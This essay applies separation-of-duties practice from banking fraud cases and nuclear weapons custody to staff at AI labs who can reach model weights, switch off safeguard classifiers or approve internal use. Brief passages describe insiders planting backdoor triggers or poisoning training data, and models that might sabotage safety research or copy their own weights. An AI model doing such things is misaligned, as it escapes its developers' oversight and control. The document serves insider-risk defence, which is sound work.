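# Separation of duties for AI lab staff with privileged access to deployed models

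## What separation of duties is, and who is exempt from it at an AI lab

Under separation of duties, an organisation divides a sensitive task so that the same person cannot authorise, carry out, record and review it. For example, an accounts clerk who can both add suppliers to the payment system and pay them can steal from the employer without help, by inventing a company, giving it a bank account the clerk controls, and paying its invoices. If one clerk adds suppliers and another pays them, the same theft needs two dishonest people, or one dishonest person and one careless one.

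The idea comes from accounting, and a good modern statement of it comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. Federal managers have had to follow GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), usually called the Green Book, since fiscal year 2026. GAO tells them to split up the work of authorising transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling the assets involved. Rearranged slightly, that gives four duties:

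- authorise: decide that the act may happen;
- carry out, or hold custody: do the act, or have the cash, the key or the file in one's hands;
- record: write down what happened, in a place that other people rely on;
- review: compare the record with the authorisation and with the asset itself.

The US Defense Department's purchase-card guidance, *Separation of Duties*, instead splits the work four ways, between contracting, receiving the goods, certifying the voucher and making the payment. It cites both honest error and fraud as reasons for the split.

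Some combinations of duties are riskier than others. A cashier who also keeps the ledger can steal money and alter the records to hide a shortage that would otherwise be found at the next count. This is presumably why CARE's *Separation of duties*, a page from the aid charity's finance manual, begins its list of principles with keeping custody of assets separate from accounting. Separation of duties is valuable largely because it makes harmful acts hard to hide, and people who expect to be caught mostly don't try.

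CARE also acknowledges that full separation may not be possible; a small office, for example, may not have four people. Where managers cannot split the work, GAO requires them to design another control. Auditors call this substitute a compensating control, and closer logging is one example. Even a complete split can be defeated by override or collusion. Override is when a manager or other senior person uses their authority to get past a control that otherwise works. Collusion is when two or more people cooperate to defeat a control that depends on their acting independently. GAO says separation lowers the risk of override but cannot remove it, because people can collude.

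### Who has access, and for how long

Privileged access is permission to do what ordinary users cannot, such as changing a live system or reading restricted files. Least privilege is the principle that each person should have only the permissions their work needs. Security engineers used to apply it mainly to job roles, which change slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a stricter version for AI agents, in which developers should tie permissions to the current task instead of a lasting identity, and any increase should need explicit authorisation. This version would suit human staff just as well.

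Under two-party control, an action cannot happen until a second authorised person approves it or joins in. The US standards body NIST calls this dual authorization. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for labs that expect attacks by the most capable states, reproduces NIST's text. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating approvers to make collusion harder, and to think about what happens when safety requires an immediate response.

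Two-party control can exist without separation of duties. Two engineers who approve each other's requests satisfy two-party control, but if they also keep the access log and check it every month, their duties are not separated. Together they can do something harmful and erase the record of it.

Standing access is permission that a person holds all the time, whether or not their current work needs it. Temporary access is granted for one task and then lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the files that make up its models with temporary access. A thief who steals the password to an account with no current permissions can't reach those files without making a request that someone else will see.

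### What a lab has to protect

Those files hold the model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company concentrates its security effort on the weights because a thief could run the model on outside machines for as long as they liked, beyond the reach of the company's monitoring and safeguards.

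Training a model to refuse harmful requests builds a safeguard into its weights, whereas a blocking classifier is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs and stops exchanges it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic built its classifiers by writing down which uses are prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable, then training language models on artificial examples of each. When the classifiers launched in May 2025, they covered only biological weapons. Because a blocking classifier is separate, someone who steals the main model's weights does not get the classifier with them, and a staff member with the right permission can switch it off without altering the main model.

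A helpful-only model is a version without the training that produces refusals. Labs have good reason to make them, because a tester measuring how much a model could help with a virology protocol learns little if the model refuses. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic trial that used a helpful-only version for this purpose. The same version would be equally useful to a malicious employee.

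Internal deployment is the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems, whether or not the lab ever releases it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Delaney and colleagues also count released models that staff use with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. Their broader definition is more useful here because a released model with its filters off differs from the product customers see. Labs often use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, and Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for six weeks before announcing it. Some models are never released. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses Anthropic's Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than the company's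 Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use.

### Four kinds of exemption

An exemption is permission for a person, an account or a flow of data to bypass a control that applies to others. Exemptions arise in at least four ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

Some staff are exempt from separation of duties because they cannot do their jobs without the power it would restrict. A bank's database administrator can edit a ledger that tellers can only add to, because someone has to repair it when it breaks. Maintenance technicians at a weapons site open and handle weapons that the guards may only watch. At an AI lab, the engineers who keep a model running work on the systems that hold its weights. Removing these exemptions would stop the work, but managers can limit them by giving fewer people the role, shortening the hours for which they hold the power, and denying them control of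 the log of their actions.

With a waiver, by contrast, the work could go on under the normal rule, but someone has decided that a named person or data flow need not follow it. A bank might let one long-standing client's payroll file skip the delay that fraud screening imposes on large batches. A weapons site might admit a repair contractor who has no clearance, on condition that a cleared employee stays beside them. Thiergart and colleagues want the same for visitors to the rooms that house a lab's most sensitive systems, with a log of everything the visitor does. Anthropic grants some outside organisations "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions" so that legitimate work in biology can proceed. As a compensating control, it vets these users by hand, looking at whether the organisation is genuine, whether it has complied with company policy and how well it protects information.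 Waivers tend to go wrong when a setting meant for a few ends up covering many. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such case, in which a flag for internal use left Anthropic's classifiers off on a platform for outside contractors.

Emergency access is a temporary bypass of normal approval, justified by urgency and reviewed afterwards. For example, a bank engineer might use a sealed administrator password to restart a failed payment run, a fire crew might enter a weapons store without the usual identity checks, or an on-call engineer at a lab might withdraw a misbehaving model from service before a second approver is available. In each case, waiting would do more harm than the bypass is likely to. GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an event, from detective controls, which discover it later. It tells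 managers who cannot put a preventive control in place to strengthen and speed up the detective ones. For emergency access, that means a prompt review by someone who did not use it. Without that review, an insider could avoid approval by declaring or causing an emergency.

The last kind of exemption is implicit in the threat model, which describes the attackers that a set of controls should stop. A threat model has to leave some attackers out, because defending against everyone costs too much. A bank may design its fraud controls to stop dishonest clerks and customers, but not a chief executive who orders the finance team to book a false entry. Planners at a weapons site may prepare for one disloyal guard, but not for two working together. At Anthropic, the security standard that the company adopted in 2025 leaves out insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model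 weights. People in such a group may still face two-party control and logging every day, but nobody has undertaken to show that those controls would stop them. No one signs for this kind of exemption and it has no expiry date, so an auditor will not find it on a list of exempt staff.

One person can hold several of these exemptions. An infrastructure engineer might have access to the weights through their role, hold a waiver for testing, carry the emergency password one week in six, and belong to a group outside the threat model. A reviewer who considers each exemption separately could find them all reasonable and miss their combined effect.

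### Four powers at a lab

Four powers deserve separate treatment at a lab: reaching the weights, changing a live model, switching off safeguards, and approving internal use.

Someone who can access the weights without a second person can copy them. Unlike a theft of cash, this leaves the original in place, so no inventory check will reveal it, and the lab cannot get the copy back. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes, and notes that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made reducing the number of people with access a priority in its 2024 study of weight security. Delaney and colleagues point out that whoever obtains the weights can then train away the safety measures.

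Anyone who can change a live model can sabotage it. An insider could poison its training data or plant a trigger, which is a phrase or pattern that makes the model misbehave only when it appears. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on such hidden behaviour, stresses that insiders can do this without the elaborate break-in an outsider would need. It also mentions press reports that an intern sabotaged model training by altering code. The allegation is thinly documented, but it illustrates that a saboteur need not be senior. Sabotage may be worse than theft in one respect, because every user of the model receives the change, and the damage can carry over to the model's successor if the model helps to build it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislation, puts malicious modification of weights in the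 same class of critical incident as theft.

A person who can single-handedly switch off a model's safeguards can use it, or let someone else use it, for whatever the safeguards blocked. Delaney and colleagues give weapons development and large-scale cyberattacks as the main dangers. Controls that monitor for large data transfers will not detect this misuse, because the weights never move. If the same switch also turns off logging, one person holds both the custody and the recording duties, which separation of duties is meant to keep apart.

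Labs may be slower to think of dividing the approval of internal use, because it is more a decision than a technical permission. Someone who can approve a new model alone can put it to work within the company's code, training systems and security tools before anyone else has judged whether that is safe. That person may also have built the model or have a deadline that depends on it. Harm can occur even if nobody has a bad motive. Delaney and colleagues worry about models that act against their developer's wishes, for instance by interfering with safety research or trying to copy their own weights elsewhere. Outsiders have little chance to catch a poor decision because they rarely know that the model exists.

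### Malice, coercion and error

A second person helps against deliberate wrongdoing, threats to staff and honest mistakes. Judging by how each of these works, this probably helps most against mistakes and least against threats.

A second approver can catch an honest mistake because the requester isn't trying to hide it, so the wrong server name or setting is visible in the request. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes building controls against this type of problem, to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than the company intends. A second approver fails to catch a mistake when they share the requester's misunderstanding, or when they approve forty requests a day and have stopped reading them. They also can't catch a mistake that nobody submits for approval, such as a bad default setting, which can stay in place for months.

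A malicious requester tries to fool or recruit the approver. They can write a plausible justification and submit it when the approver is busy. They may also be able to choose who approves. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in a hundred would help a thief. If the system assigns an approver at random, the thief has a 1 per cent chance of getting a willing one. If the thief can choose among fifty eligible colleagues and knows whom to ask, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. Rotating approvers, as NIST suggests, pushes the odds back towards 1 per cent, provided that the thief cannot wait for a willing approver's turn.

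Coercion is harder to guard against. Anthropic lists coercing employees among the physical attacks it considered. A coerced employee has valid credentials, a believable reason for the request and a clean record, so background checks at hiring will have found nothing. Two-party control still helps, because the employee can truthfully tell whoever is threatening them that they cannot do it alone, which makes threatening one person less useful. But an intelligence service that can threaten one employee's family can also threaten a second employee's. Delaney and colleagues ask labs to report whether staff have a confidential channel for saying that someone is targeting them. Such a channel lets a frightened employee stop the act without openly refusing, which two-party control does not.

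## How finance controls people who can bypass its rules

Banks divide the work of even a routine trade among several departments. Suppose a trader agrees by phone to buy €2 million of shares from another bank. The trader works in the front office, which deals with the market, and enters the shares, quantity, price, seller and payment date into the bank's system. At this point the bank has only the trader's word that the trade happened.

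Middle-office staff, who report to a different manager than the trader does, compare each trade's price with the market's and the trader's total position with a limit. This stops a trader from overpaying a friend with the bank's money or betting more than the bank has agreed to risk. It doesn't stop a trader from making up a trade with an ordinary price. The back office, which settles trades by exchanging the money for the shares, is responsible for catching made-up trades. Before it pays, it asks the other bank to confirm the trade, using contact details from its own files because a trader could supply an accomplice's phone number.

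The payment then goes through maker-checker, the banking term for two-party control over a transaction. One clerk, the maker, enters the instruction. Another, the checker, compares it with the confirmed trade and releases the money. The software rejects a release from the login that entered the instruction. This stops a clerk from sending the €2 million to a private account and catches typing errors such as an extra zero.

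The last step is reconciliation, in which someone who took no part in the trade compares the bank's books with outside records, such as a statement from the institution that holds its shares. A theft that got past the earlier checks shows up as a mismatch between the two. If staff reconcile an account once a month, a thief has up to a month to hide the mismatch with another false entry.

### Compulsory leave

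Banks force some of their staff to take holidays because hiding missing money takes regular work. Suppose a clerk steals €1,000 that a customer sent to pay a bill. To keep that customer from complaining, the clerk credits them with the next €1,000 to arrive, which a second customer sent, and must then use a third customer's payment to credit the second. This works only while the clerk handles the incoming payments. If a colleague takes over for a fortnight and credits each payment to whoever sent it, one customer's account stays short, and that customer calls to ask why.

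The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asks banks in its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996, last revised in October 2025) to keep people in sensitive posts away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. It wants the ban to cover electronic access as well as the office, another employee to process the absent person's daily work, and the absence to last until all pending transactions have cleared. A trader could otherwise keep a fraud going by logging in remotely, or if their work waited until they returned. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, says in an examination manual quoted by BankersOnline that an embezzler usually has to be present to alter records and answer questions.

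In practice, the two-week leave rule may miss the people with the most power. In *Two-week vacation requirement* (2018), a discussion on a bankers' forum, one contributor describes it as a control for tellers, traders, and accounting and wire-transfer staff that would not normally include executive management. The insurance corporation's manual does cover officers, so the custom this contributor describes may not hold everywhere. Leave also works only against fraud that needs upkeep, so it would not catch someone who copies a file once.

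### What the rules assume about managers

A finance director can tell a clerk to book a fake sale, and the clerk, the checker and the person who reconciles the account may all do as they're told. Large-scale accounting fraud by executives at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404(a) requires the management of a public company to assess every year whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, issued in 2004 and since replaced, set out how auditors should examine management's assessment alongside the accounts.

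Most US companies judge whether their controls are effective using a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of accounting and finance associations that published it in 1992 and revised it in 2013. The framework has five components: the control environment (roughly, the example that leaders set), risk assessment, control activities such as approvals and divided duties, information and communication, and monitoring. GAO's Green Book adapts it for government. Like GAO, COSO accepts that override and collusion can defeat a sound system.

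Under ISA 240, the international fraud standard, auditors must consider the risk that managers will override controls at every company, however honest the managers seem. Auditors also start by presuming that a company may have misstated its revenue, but they can drop that presumption if they document a good reason. Ciferi's *ISA 240 fraud guide*, written for practising auditors, lists three tests that the override risk requires in every audit.

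The first test is of journal entries, which change the accounts directly and may have no invoice or payment behind them, so they are the easiest way for a senior person to improve the reported results. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* tells US auditors to learn how the company controls these entries and then to examine a selection of them. A large company makes too many to read them all, so auditors look for features that PCAOB associates with fraud, including entries to accounts that staff seldom use, entries by people who don't normally make them, round numbers, and entries at the end of the period with little or no explanation. A €5,000,000 addition to revenue, made late on 31 December from the finance director's login with no description, would have most of these features.

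Auditors also review accounting estimates for bias. A company has to estimate how many customers will never pay and how long its machines will last, and any one estimate may be defensible. If every estimate errs toward higher profit, and last year's did too, the auditor has reason to think that someone chose them to raise profit. Finally, auditors ask about the business purpose of any large and unusual transaction. A sale in the last week of December to a company that the seller secretly controls, with a promise to buy the goods back in January, serves only to improve the December figures.

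*International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2025), issued by the board that writes international audit rules, requires auditors to apply a "fraud lens" when they identify risks. It applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Ciferi adds that auditors must also evaluate the evidence as a whole at the end. None of this prevents an override. Auditors arrive after the event, check only a sample, and look for errors big enough to mislead investors. They would find nothing if a manager waived a security check without moving any money. Other fields could most easily borrow the starting assumption, which lets a reviewer investigate without first accusing anyone.

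### Emergency accounts

Large companies also need a way to let someone past the controls in a hurry. Many of them keep their accounts in software from the German company SAP, where an ordinary accountant or engineer has narrow permissions. If a payroll run fails the night before payday, somebody may need much broader ones for an hour. SAP calls the account that provides them a firefighter ID. SAP's *Preparing Emergency Access Management* and the related guides describe a procedure with a different person at each end:

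1. The user asks for superuser access and gives a reason.
2. The owner of that firefighter ID approves or refuses the request.
3. The approval carries an end date, after which the access lapses.
4. The user opens a session and makes the repair, while the system keeps a detailed log of what they do.
5. The software sends the log to a controller, who reads it and signs it off.
6. Auditors later check a selection of sessions to see whether the stated reasons match the use.

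This control depends mostly on the controller's review of the log, because the access is broad enough to do almost anything. *What is the SAP GRC Firefighter Controller?*, a guide from the consultancy NTT DATA, lists some of the questions a controller should ask, such as whether there is an incident number, whether the user explained the need properly, and whether they chose the right ID for the job. SAP's *Monitoring the Emergency Access Session* explains that a controller who isn't satisfied can send the log back for an explanation or forward it to someone else. SAP also has to allow for the approval system itself breaking. SAP PRESS's *Emergency Access Management with SAP GRC* describes a decentralised setup in which users start firefighter sessions directly from the business system when the central one is down.

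The procedure has at least three weak points. First, approval covers a period, so the user can open any number of sessions until the end date without asking again. A year-long approval is in effect standing access with better logging. Second, the reviewer may also be the user. itelligence's *The Importance of Firefighter Log Analysis for SAP GRC Firefighter Controller* tells administrators to install two separate software corrections to stop controllers from approving logs of their own sessions, which means that some systems without them allowed it. Third, controllers get tired. The same guide calls the stream of notifications "really annoying" and explains how to bundle them into one a day. That's sensible, but a controller with thirty logs waiting at the end of the day is unlikely to work through all of NTT DATA's questions for each one.

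### Barings: trading and settlement under one man

Nick Leeson was both general manager and head trader of the Singapore futures subsidiary of Barings, a London merchant bank. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Leeson was supposed to make small, safe profits from price differences between exchanges, but he gambled on the direction of the Japanese market and hid his losses in an account meant for correcting clerical errors. Administrators took over the Barings parent company on 26 February 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). IIA-Australia, the Australian internal auditors' institute, reports that Leeson's operation had declared profits of about £54 million since January 1993 while losing more than £827 million.

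Nick Leeson's exemption was that he ran both trading and the back office. Finance Train's *Barings Bank*, summarizing the official inquiry, stresses that his employers let him stay in charge of both throughout. The people who should have confirmed his trades and reconciled his accounts therefore worked for him and recorded what he told them to. This role exemption was especially bad because the job didn't need it. Many firms trade futures with a head trader who has no say over settlement.

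Barings had several warnings. Its internal auditors visited Singapore in the summer of 1994 and pointed out that Leeson could override the controls because he ran both trading and the back office. They recommended that he give up several back-office duties, but he kept them. At times the bank attributed as much as a fifth of its published profits to Singapore, a remarkable share for a small office doing low-risk business. The exchange was also demanding increasing amounts of margin, the cash a trader must deposit against possible losses. Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, who investigated for the Singapore government, found that Baring Securities received details of the margin calls every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

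Information that could have exposed Leeson was reaching his employers long before the collapse. Nobody independent of him had the job of comparing it with the profits he reported, and it was unclear which manager he answered to. Managers also had little reason to investigate an office that seemed to be earning so much of their profit. Hansard's *HL Deb 21 July 1995 vol 566 cc527-62* (1995) records the House of Lords debate on the inquiry's findings, in which Lord Eatwell listed "a total management failure at Barings" as a cause alongside Leeson's own concealed trading.

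### Société Générale: trades that nobody confirmed

The French bank Société Générale had, on paper, the separation of duties that Barings lacked. Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader who had started out in the middle office, had no authority over the people who checked his trades. He still built up unauthorised bets that reached €30 billion in 2007 and €49 billion in January 2008, although his desk's risk limit was €125 million. The bets cost the bank €4.9 billion. *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's internal inspectors, explains how he built them up.

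Kerviel hid each real bet behind a fictitious trade in the opposite direction, so the desk seemed to be taking hardly any risk. The inspectors found 947 such entries, and another 115 pairs of fake purchases and sales at different prices, which hid profits and losses he had already made. The back office should catch a fictitious trade as soon as it asks the other side to confirm it. Kerviel chose kinds of entry that the normal checks reached late or not at all, and cancelled them before anyone asked for confirmation.

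| Type of entry | Gap in the checks |
|---|---|
| Trade with a start date far in the future | Staff sought no confirmation until a few days before that date |
| Trade with ClickOptions, a subsidiary of the bank | Staff sought no confirmation, and reconciled the two sets of books once a month |
| Trade with a placeholder such as "pending" in place of the other party's name | The trade counted in the risk figures but did not reach the accounts |
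| Provision, a manual correction to the value of a trader's positions | Staff checked these only at month end, and the software let traders enter them |

Each gap had an ordinary justification. Banks commonly wait to confirm a trade dated far ahead until nearer the date, and a trade between two parts of the same group looks harmless. The exemptions applied to types of transaction, not to Kerviel personally, but he knew the checking departments well enough to combine the exemptions. The most direct way to catch him would have been a control on trades that were entered and then cancelled, but the bank had none.

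Even so, the inspectors found that the checks had raised 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, 39 directly linked to the fraud and 25 indirectly. In July 2007, for example, staff noticed a trade of €7 billion with a fictitious counterparty and a provision of minus €4 billion. In November the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to ask about his strategy, mentioning that he had bought 6,000 futures on the German share index, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. His bosses also knew that he didn't like taking leave. One of them raised it formally four times, and accepted his father's death as the explanation.

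The checking staff mostly did exactly what their procedures told them to do. When they had to clear up a discrepancy, they asked Kerviel about it, he made it disappear by cancelling or changing the trade, and they closed the matter. They seldom checked whether his explanations were true, and he forged e-mails on seven occasions to support them. Because he varied his methods, different departments received different alerts and none of them saw the whole series. One employee later admitted to the inspectors that she had not understood the explanation he gave her. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007 and was not replaced for two and a half months. During that time Kerviel signed off some of his own results and built up a position of €5.5 billion. The new manager had no trading experience and did not look at the daily list of trades, which would have revealed the fraud.

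A middle-office assistant may also have colluded with Kerviel. His job included the first check on Kerviel's trades, and he entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious ones. The inspectors could not question him because of the criminal investigation, and left it to the courts to decide whether he knew what those trades were for. They concluded that Kerviel's superiors did not know about the fraud, which Kerviel has always disputed. Because the inspectors worked for the bank, that conclusion deserves more caution than their account of the trades, which they rebuilt from the bank's records.

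Kerviel was finally caught because another team had a copy of the data that he couldn't edit. Early in January 2008 he replaced the subsidiary's name with an outside firm's on eight fictitious trades. The trades were then included in the calculation of how much the bank would lose if that firm failed, and the total was enormous. He cancelled them on 9 January, and the risk staff considered the problem solved. But the team that works out how much capital the bank must hold was using data from 8 January, which still included the trades. This time people kept asking questions. Kerviel changed his story and named a different bank. On Saturday 19 January a colleague followed up a suggestion to ring that bank, the kind of early check Kerviel had arranged his trades to avoid, and the call revealed that the trade was fictitious.

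### FTX: an exemption in the code

FTX was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges until it collapsed in November 2022. Its majority owner, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned 90 per cent of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was one of FTX's biggest customers. FTX let customers borrow to trade, and protected itself with software that automatically sold a customer's holdings when they no longer covered the debt. In May 2022, Bankman-Fried described this system to Congress as "safe, tested and conservative".

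In mid-2020 Bankman-Fried told subordinates to change FTX's software so that Alameda, unlike any other customer, could have a negative balance, according to a complaint by US securities regulators described in Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022). The *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, similarly alleges that Alameda had an essentially unlimited line of credit, faster execution of trades and an exemption from automatic selling. This special treatment included a setting that the CFTC's *Release Number 8644-22* (2022) calls the "allow negative flag". A second account, under a different name, had the same flag and helped to hide what Alameda owed, according to The Block's *FTX used 'weird Korean account' to mask Alameda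 liabilities, CFTC says*.

These documents are accusations, but a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) puts the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

An exchange might have an honest reason to treat a firm like Alameda differently. Alameda was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that other customers can always trade, and a sudden forced sale of its holdings could disrupt the whole market. An honest exemption would have had a cap, an expiry date and an independent person watching the balance. Alameda instead had an effectively limitless credit line that customers did not know about.

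The plainest warning sign was public knowledge. Bankman-Fried owned both the FTX exchange and Alameda, a firm that traded on it. FTX responded by claiming a separation that did not exist. In August 2022 Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, told an interviewer, "we keep them quite separate in terms of day-to-day operations". According to the CFTC, the two firms shared offices, technology and senior staff, and Bankman-Fried could still sign for Alameda's bank accounts after he gave up the title of chief executive. Outsiders could not check FTX's claims of separation without seeing the code or the ledger.

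The insiders who could see the exemptions were in no position to object. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, and Nishad Singh, a senior engineer, built them at Bankman-Fried's direction, as the agency alleged in this complaint and in a CFTC complaint against Singh. Requiring two engineers to approve every code change would have made no difference, since the two engineers would have been Wang and Singh. Maker-checker works only if the checker can safely refuse, and only the company's owner could have backed a refusal by either of them.

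### Teams too small to divide

A common objection to these controls is that a branch or a young company with five people can't have a front, middle and back office. Leeson's double role would have looked like a sensible way to save money when the Singapore office was new. The usual answer is to use compensating controls. One person can prepare a payment and another release it, and an outside accountant can reconcile the account from statements sent directly by the bank. Small banks adapt compulsory leave in a similar way. In *Two Weeks Vacation Rules* (2003), another thread on the bankers' forum, one contributor passes on a consultant's suggestion that staff take one week of holiday and spend a second week working in an unrelated part of the bank. The US national bank regulator's handbook, which another contributor quotes in *Two-week vacation requirement*, states the principle that people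 in sensitive posts should not have "absolute control" over an area.

This is a good reply when the substitute comes from outside the small team. It fails if the reviewer depends on the person under review, as FTX's engineers did, or if that person handles the records before the reviewer sees them. An accountant who reconciles from a statement printed by the bookkeeper, for example, is relying on the bookkeeper for the evidence. The reply also fails when the reviewer doesn't understand the work well enough to tell whether a confident explanation is true, which was a large part of the trouble at Société Générale. In a specialised team of five, there may be nobody else who understands the work that well.

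The other limit of compensating controls is that most are detective, so they catch misuse only after it happens. That is often good enough for a stolen payment, because the bank may be able to recall the money, sue for it or claim on its insurance. But if a single act can do irreversible damage, a review the following week is too late. A team too small to have a second person approve such an act needs to borrow an approver from elsewhere.

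## How weapons custody controls people who must be trusted

Because nobody can undo a nuclear explosion, the US armed forces put more effort into preventing harmful acts than into detecting them afterwards. Technicians, loading crews and guards all have to work near the weapons, so the military limits what any one of them can do.

Even so, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility that an event occurs, with no absolute assurance that it won't.

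### The two-person rule

At least two authorised people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which is still current in an amended form, both must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised step in the task. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) turns this into five conditions. Each member of the team must:

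- hold a certificate from the personnel reliability programme, which vets people who work with nuclear weapons;
- know the safety and security requirements of the task;
- be able to spot a wrong act promptly;
- have passed a course on nuclear weapons safety and security;
- have been assigned to that task.

The course ends with a closed-book test of at least 20 questions and a pass mark of 80 per cent, and people retake it every 15 months.

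Ordinary two-party control often lacks the third condition, that the second person can recognize a wrong act. If a technician fits a part wrongly in front of a cook, the cook won't be able to tell. At Société Générale, an employee accepted an explanation from Jérôme Kerviel that she didn't understand. The Air Force also expects the second person to step in at once to stop a wrong act, and to report it.

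The Air Force doesn't let two people with only interim certificates form a team, and the person who controls entry to an area can't count as the second person for someone working inside it. A visitor who doesn't qualify needs an escort of two people who do, both able to recognise a wrong act.

The US government calls information about how to bypass a weapon's protections Sigma 14. Anyone with access to it may not join a two-person team that could reach a weapon, and the Department of Defense requires the armed services to track who has had access. The rule applies whether or not anyone suspects these people, because its purpose is to separate the knowledge needed to defeat the safeguards from the opportunity to use it. Société Générale failed to do this when it moved Kerviel from the middle office to the trading desk.

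### No-lone zones and divided secrets

A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical component. Staff mark its boundary inside the building but not outside, to avoid showing an intruder where to look. The U.S. Air Force counts it as a violation if a lone person had enough time and close enough access to tamper, so briefly losing sight of a colleague is not always a violation. For example, someone may go alone into a lavatory within the zone if they can't reach anything important from there and the rest of the team know where they are.

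When a critical component is in storage, locks can replace the second person. One approved method is a concrete vault with two padlocks on every entrance, so that no one person can open both. Motion and door sensors report to a separate room where someone is always on duty.

Two people who work together every day may become friends or accomplices, so for some components the Air Force guards against the pair as it would against one untrustworthy person. Under split knowledge, no individual or two-person team may learn all the information a component contains. Under split handling, no team may have access to all the parts that make up the launch function. A conspiracy would then have to include people from another team, who may work in a different place.

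The Air Force also separates custody from recording when it uses seals. A seal is a wire or tag that breaks if someone opens a cover or moves a switch. Only two-person teams may install seals, and other people must store and account for the unused ones. Otherwise, a technician could break a seal, do damage and replace the seal with an identical one from storage.

The Air Force combines these methods during some maintenance at missile launch centres, when one qualified person may monitor a door alone after the critical components have been removed from the room. In one version of this exception, two combination locks secure the door. The person watching it knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also puts a numbered seal on the door and reads the number to somebody off the site, once when closing the door and again when reopening it. No spare seals may stay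 on the site. This is a good model for a waiver because the Air Force specifies what must replace the second person.

People can break most of the safety rules in an emergency, such as a fire or an attack. The Air Force says that practising for war doesn't count as an emergency, so a commander can't use a busy exercise as an excuse. Even in a real emergency, the Department of Defense forbids anyone to use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order, or to hand one over to allied forces without an order permitting it. Staff can therefore save a weapon from a burning building without a second person, but they can't fire it without an order. SAP's firefighter accounts, by contrast, give a user with an urgent task almost unlimited power.

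### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a device that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Related systems on bombers and land-based missiles require a code before a crew can arm the bombs or launch the missile. Some weapons also have a mechanism that disables critical parts on command, or one that detects tampering and disables the weapon automatically.

The crew get the code to unlock a weapon only when an authorised order arrives, so before then even two disloyal officers with a weapon in front of them have no code to use or leak. The Department of Defense says only that the locks "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. Someone with enough time and skill might get round one, which is another reason to keep people with Sigma 14 access away from the weapons.

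A lock also protects a weapon only if its code stays secret. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that commanders who worried about delays had kept the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force later denied that it had ever used such a code. Commanders have reason to worry about delays because they answer for a missile that fails to launch as well as for one that launches without permission.

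### Personnel reliability

Under the personnel reliability programme, a certifying official, usually the unit's commander, decides who may work near the weapons. The official reviews each person's security investigation, personnel file and health records, and interviews them. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), everyone selected is subject to drug testing, and people in certain command-and-control posts also face random lie-detector tests about contact with foreign intelligence.

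The checks continue for as long as someone holds the job. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires military members to take a drug test every calendar year. People who join must agree to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records. If a doctor prescribes someone a sedating drug that could affect their judgement, the certifying official must be told immediately. If someone has been away and unobserved for more than 60 days, officials screen their records for that period and interview them before they return to duty.

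A certifying official acting alone can suspend someone from nuclear duties while looking into a problem. Permanent removal also needs approval from a reviewing official, who can't be the certifying official for the same unit. This protects staff from a commander with a grudge and lets someone above the commander see the cases. The reviewing official also vets the certifying official.

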